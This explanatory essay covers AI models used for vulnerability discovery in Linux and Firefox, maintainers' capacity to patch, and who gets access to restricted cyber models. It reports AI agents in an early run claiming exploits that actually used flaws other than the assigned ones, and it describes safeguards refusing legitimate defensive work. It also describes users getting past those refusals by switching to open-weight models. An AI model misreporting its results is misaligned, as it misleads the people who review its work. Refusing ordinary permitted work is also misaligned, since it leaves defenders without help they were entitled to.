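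OpenAI's results in the Firefox browser are easier to trace from discovery to repair. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated as high severity. ETV Bharat reports that the model also showed that 30 known problems were worse than people had thought. OpenAI sent Mozilla reproducible tests and proposed patches with its reports. According to OpenAI, Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of the findings by the 5 November announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* later described all 81 as patched.

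Firefox is close to the best case for a head start because one well-staffed organisation controls the code and most copies of the browser update themselves. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on phones, servers and supercomputers, is a harder case because many companies ship their own versions of it.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a mid-October search of the kernel. AI agents first picked out the roughly 7 per cent of the code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach. Other agents looked for flaws there, tried to trigger each one, wrote exploits and drafted patches. The run cost about $1.2 million. The exploits let someone who already has a limited account take full control of the machine, but Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) notes that they don't by themselves let anyone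 in from the internet.

Press accounts of the result disagree. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* has "patched" in its headline, and The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says the owners had patched all the flaws. Zon.it's *GPT-6 Cyber trova 948 potenziali falle in Linux* (2026) notes that some reports describe 948 potential problems and another describes 948 working exploits. Most of the confusion comes from mixing up stages of the work, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes in detail.

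| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2,308 | Possible flaws that the agents reported |
| 1,724 | Flaws that the agents managed to trigger |
| 1,169 | Working exploits that gave full control |
| 948 | Distinct flaws behind those exploits |
| 588 | Flaws among the 948 that nobody had previously reported |
| 304 | Critical findings that OpenAI had sent to maintainers with draft patches by early November |
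| 61 | Flaws among the 948 that the main Linux kernel had fixed when OpenAI finished its analysis |

OpenAI therefore had 948 flaws with both a working exploit and a draft patch. The drafts were proposals for the kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes go in. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, the maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws, or about 6 per cent. At that rate, they would fix about 18 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, close to the invented 20 per cent, but ten days is too short to establish a trend.

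Infobae says the maintainers made those 61 fixes on their own, so OpenAI can't claim credit for them. Another 299 flaws were under public discussion. Subtracting the 61 and the 299 from 948 leaves exactly 588, the figure that Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* takes from Fortune. That suggests other people had independently found 360 of the flaws, or 38 per cent. Attackers may have found some of them too, without access to OpenAI's restricted model.

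### A new model restarts the search

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol produced exploits for 166 flaws with the same system, according to ETV Bharat. In October, GPT-6 Cyber did so for more than five times as many, after three more months of work to make the kernel safer. It also found 81 serious flaws in Firefox, even though Mozilla had already used several generations of leading models on the browser and fixed 423 security bugs in one April release.

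Repeated head starts can keep defenders ahead even if the software is never free of flaws and each new model finds more of them, provided that defenders keep getting the better model first and can fix flaws as fast as it finds them. Attackers who get a model as good as Sol will mostly find flaws that Sol could find. Defenders with GPT-6 Cyber can fix those flaws before attackers get a model that can find the harder ones.

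### The people who have to fix everything

The second condition is more doubtful. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quoted kernel maintainers as saying they were "completely overwhelmed". TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, published a graph of the steep rise.

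By November, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, was cautiously hopeful. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, a part of the kernel, had told him that AI was supplying more fixes than bug reports there. Torvalds thought that most other areas hadn't reached this point but that this might be starting to change, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. ITPro reports that he also wrote that fixes overtaking reports "sounds lovely if true".

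Linux has more people to sort through bug reports than most open-source projects. Smaller projects have complained about a flood of poor AI-written reports, and some have closed their bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. The Internet Bug Bounty suspended its awards while it worked out how to handle the volume, according to SoylentNews' *Linux cryptographic code flaw offers fast route to root*. The poor reports come largely from tools anyone can use, so restricting the strongest models won't stop them.

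A report that comes with a tested exploit and a sensible patch takes much less work to handle than a bare claim that something looks wrong, but someone still has to check it. In an early run of OpenAI's system, agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check. Its researchers review every exploit and patch before sending it, and they followed the Linux community's advice to start with the most serious flaws. This spares the maintainers some work, but it also leaves hundreds of flaws waiting while the head start runs out.

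### How a patch helps attackers

The honeypot study suggested that attackers can learn from a patch where to look for a flaw. In ExploitBench, the best models could already write some working exploits when given a patch. Help Net Security quotes OpenAI as expecting that within a few years "even less capable models may be able to develop exploits once disclosed". Attackers may therefore be able to use a published fix to exploit a flaw long before open-weight models can find that flaw unaided.

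In the example above, an owner who installs fixes a month late has 512 flaws after four months, about 100 of which already have a public patch. An owner who installs fixes three months late has 410 flaws after seven months, 200 of which have a public patch. Restricting a model does little to protect either owner from attacks on these patched flaws, because attackers can use the patches to skip the hardest part of the search.

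The maker of a closed product can prepare a fix in private and send it to everyone on the same day. Linux developers usually work in public, and each distribution (a packaged version of Linux, such as Ubuntu or Debian) must then deliver the fix to its own users. SoylentNews describes a flaw called Copy Fail that the security company Theori found in 2026 with the help of its AI scanner. A ten-line demonstration script exploited it on almost all distributions released since 2017. Debian, Ubuntu and SUSE shipped patches, while Red Hat first planned to defer its fix and then changed its mind.

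Linux distributions can shorten this delay. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, moved to a two-week cycle for stable updates because AI was finding so many flaws, as Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports. That helps people who install updates when they arrive, but it helps much less at a power station, where an operator may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install them. In the Dragos tests on a mock power plant, OpenAI's models found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the settings of protective relays, the devices that cut the current when something goes wrong.

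Withholding patches wouldn't solve the problem, because the flaws would stay open to anyone who found them independently. Other people apparently did find more than a third of the flaws OpenAI found in Linux. Defenders would gain more from installing patches faster. OpenAI's researchers advise treating a well-resourced attacker with a limited account on an out-of-date system as if they had full control of it.

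### Defenders without approval

When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, every user benefits, including those who could never get access to GPT-6 Cyber. This is the best argument for giving a strong model to a few organisations first. Glasswing's named launch partners are all headquartered in the United States, but people around the world use their products.

The argument doesn't cover software that only one organisation uses. Nobody at Mozilla or Microsoft will look for flaws in a small firm's booking system or in the settings of a hospital's network. The firm or hospital has to do that work itself or hire someone, so its own access to a model matters.

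In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a problem that needed only a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He could have applied for verified access, but he objected to sending identity documents, giving up any exemption from data retention and waiting several business days for an answer that might be no. Instead, he used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model on European servers, to confirm the problem, fix it and check the fix.

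This is one angry blog post, without logs that would let anyone check what triggered the block. Still, its objection to the waiting time is a good one. The engineer didn't set out to do security research, so had no reason to apply beforehand. A developer that helps only people who have already applied will fail to help many programmers when they discover a security problem.

Large organisations can have the same trouble during an attack. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) is named for the time defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate security work. Bianco writes for Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which is a Glasswing launch partner and one of GPT-6 Cyber's first users. His main example is Hugging Face, whose usual hosted model refused to help investigate the July break-in. Switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response.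 Hugging Face could switch because hosting such models is its business, and Bianco doubts that most organisations could do the same during a crisis.

Bianco recommends that security teams keep a fallback for when a model refuses, or use a model that won't refuse. A fallback seems sensible even for approved users, since an approval can lapse and a service can fail. Attackers who avoid refusals by choosing open-weight models usually give up some capability, so his broader claim that refusals don't hinder attackers is slightly overstated. But much defensive work, such as reading a log or repairing one line of code, doesn't need the best model, and a refusal there hinders the defender more than it hinders any attacker.

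Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA. The difference between tiers can be large. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, failing only one of what were presumably 20, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused them all. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* says the tasks cover business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL.

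Those tasks involve attacking software remotely, which OpenAI didn't intend Blue to allow, so the result doesn't show how often Blue users meet refusals in everyday defensive work. There are few public figures on that, and even fewer on how long applicants wait or how many get turned down. Bianco suggests that organisations track their own refusal rates. If many published the results, customers could compare providers better than they can from company benchmarks and complaints.

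Defenders outside the United States face a further obstacle, because governments can influence who gets access. US organisations were the first to regain Mythos 5 after the June export controls, and the first to get Mythos 5.1. A foreign hospital still gets Microsoft's fixes, but it may have to wait longer than an American one to test its own systems with the same model.

### Tiers, subsidies and quicker checks

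Developers' simplest answer to these complaints is a middle tier, which lets many people do defensive work without giving all of them a model that writes exploits. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders and lists secure code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking patches among its uses. If Blue reliably allows that work, most small firms don't need Red. The researchers complain that Blue still blocks much of the defensive work that requires proving an attack succeeds.

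Money can help defenders who qualify for access but can't afford it. OpenAI announced a $1 billion subsidy programme for defenders with few resources, including governments. Anthropic committed to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations, in addition to its usage credits for Glasswing participants. Credits pay for finding flaws, but maintainers were already struggling to deal with the flaws people had found. The money would probably do more good if more of it paid people to review and ship fixes.

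A developer can also do the security work for people who never apply for access. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which the security company Trail of Bits uses OpenAI's models on open-source software. Its engineers set up an automated testing lab in less than a day and estimated that building it by hand would have taken at least several weeks. OpenAI says it also uses a significant amount of its computing power to work on open-source flaws for free. Maintainers receive the findings without having to prove anything about themselves, but OpenAI and its partners choose which projects to help first.

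Automated verification could deal with the engineer's complaint about waiting. Most of a company's code sits in a repository, which is online storage that records who may change the code. An AI developer could check within minutes that a user has permission to change the original repository, then relax the safeguards for repairs to that code. The check would have to identify the original, because an attacker can copy an open-source program into a new repository and would control the copy. It also wouldn't show that the user has permission to attack a running website. For repairs to a user's own code, though, it would be better evidence of permission than a passport, and it would reveal less about the user.

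### Who should choose the defenders

OpenAI has said that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In *Daybreak* (2026), it also says it wants to "democratize" the patching of vulnerable software. Its programme only partly fits these statements. Individuals can apply for Blue, whereas Glasswing was open only to invited organisations.

At the higher levels, OpenAI does decide centrally which organisations get Red and GPT-6 Cyber, partly by judging how much each organisation could strengthen security more widely. This means comparing one defender's importance with another's. There are good reasons to do this for a model that OpenAI rates as Critical for cyber risk, but the remark describes Blue better than Red.

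A private company also has its own interests in these decisions. OpenAI offers Codex Security, a tool that finds and helps fix flaws, and some of the security companies that apply for its restricted models may sell competing products. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has turned anyone down for that reason, but an applicant who suspected it would struggle to find out unless OpenAI gave reasons for refusals and let someone independent hear appeals. OpenAI could also publish its waiting times and approval rates without helping attackers.

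Government control would make decisions about access more accountable to voters, but not necessarily fairer to defenders abroad, whom the June export controls barred. A professional body could vouch for applicants instead, much as CREST's certificates count towards approval for testing British government systems. If several developers accepted the same certificate, researchers wouldn't have to apply to each company separately, but an expensive certificate would again exclude those who couldn't afford it.

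Open training avoids these disputes because it excludes no one by policy. People who can't afford OffSec's exam fee miss out on the certificate, but they can still learn the skill. Someone OpenAI turns down for GPT-6 Cyber can't get the same capability by studying harder, at least not in time to repair 948 flaws. They can use an open-weight model that is some months behind, which may be good enough for a one-line repair but not for finding what the best models find.
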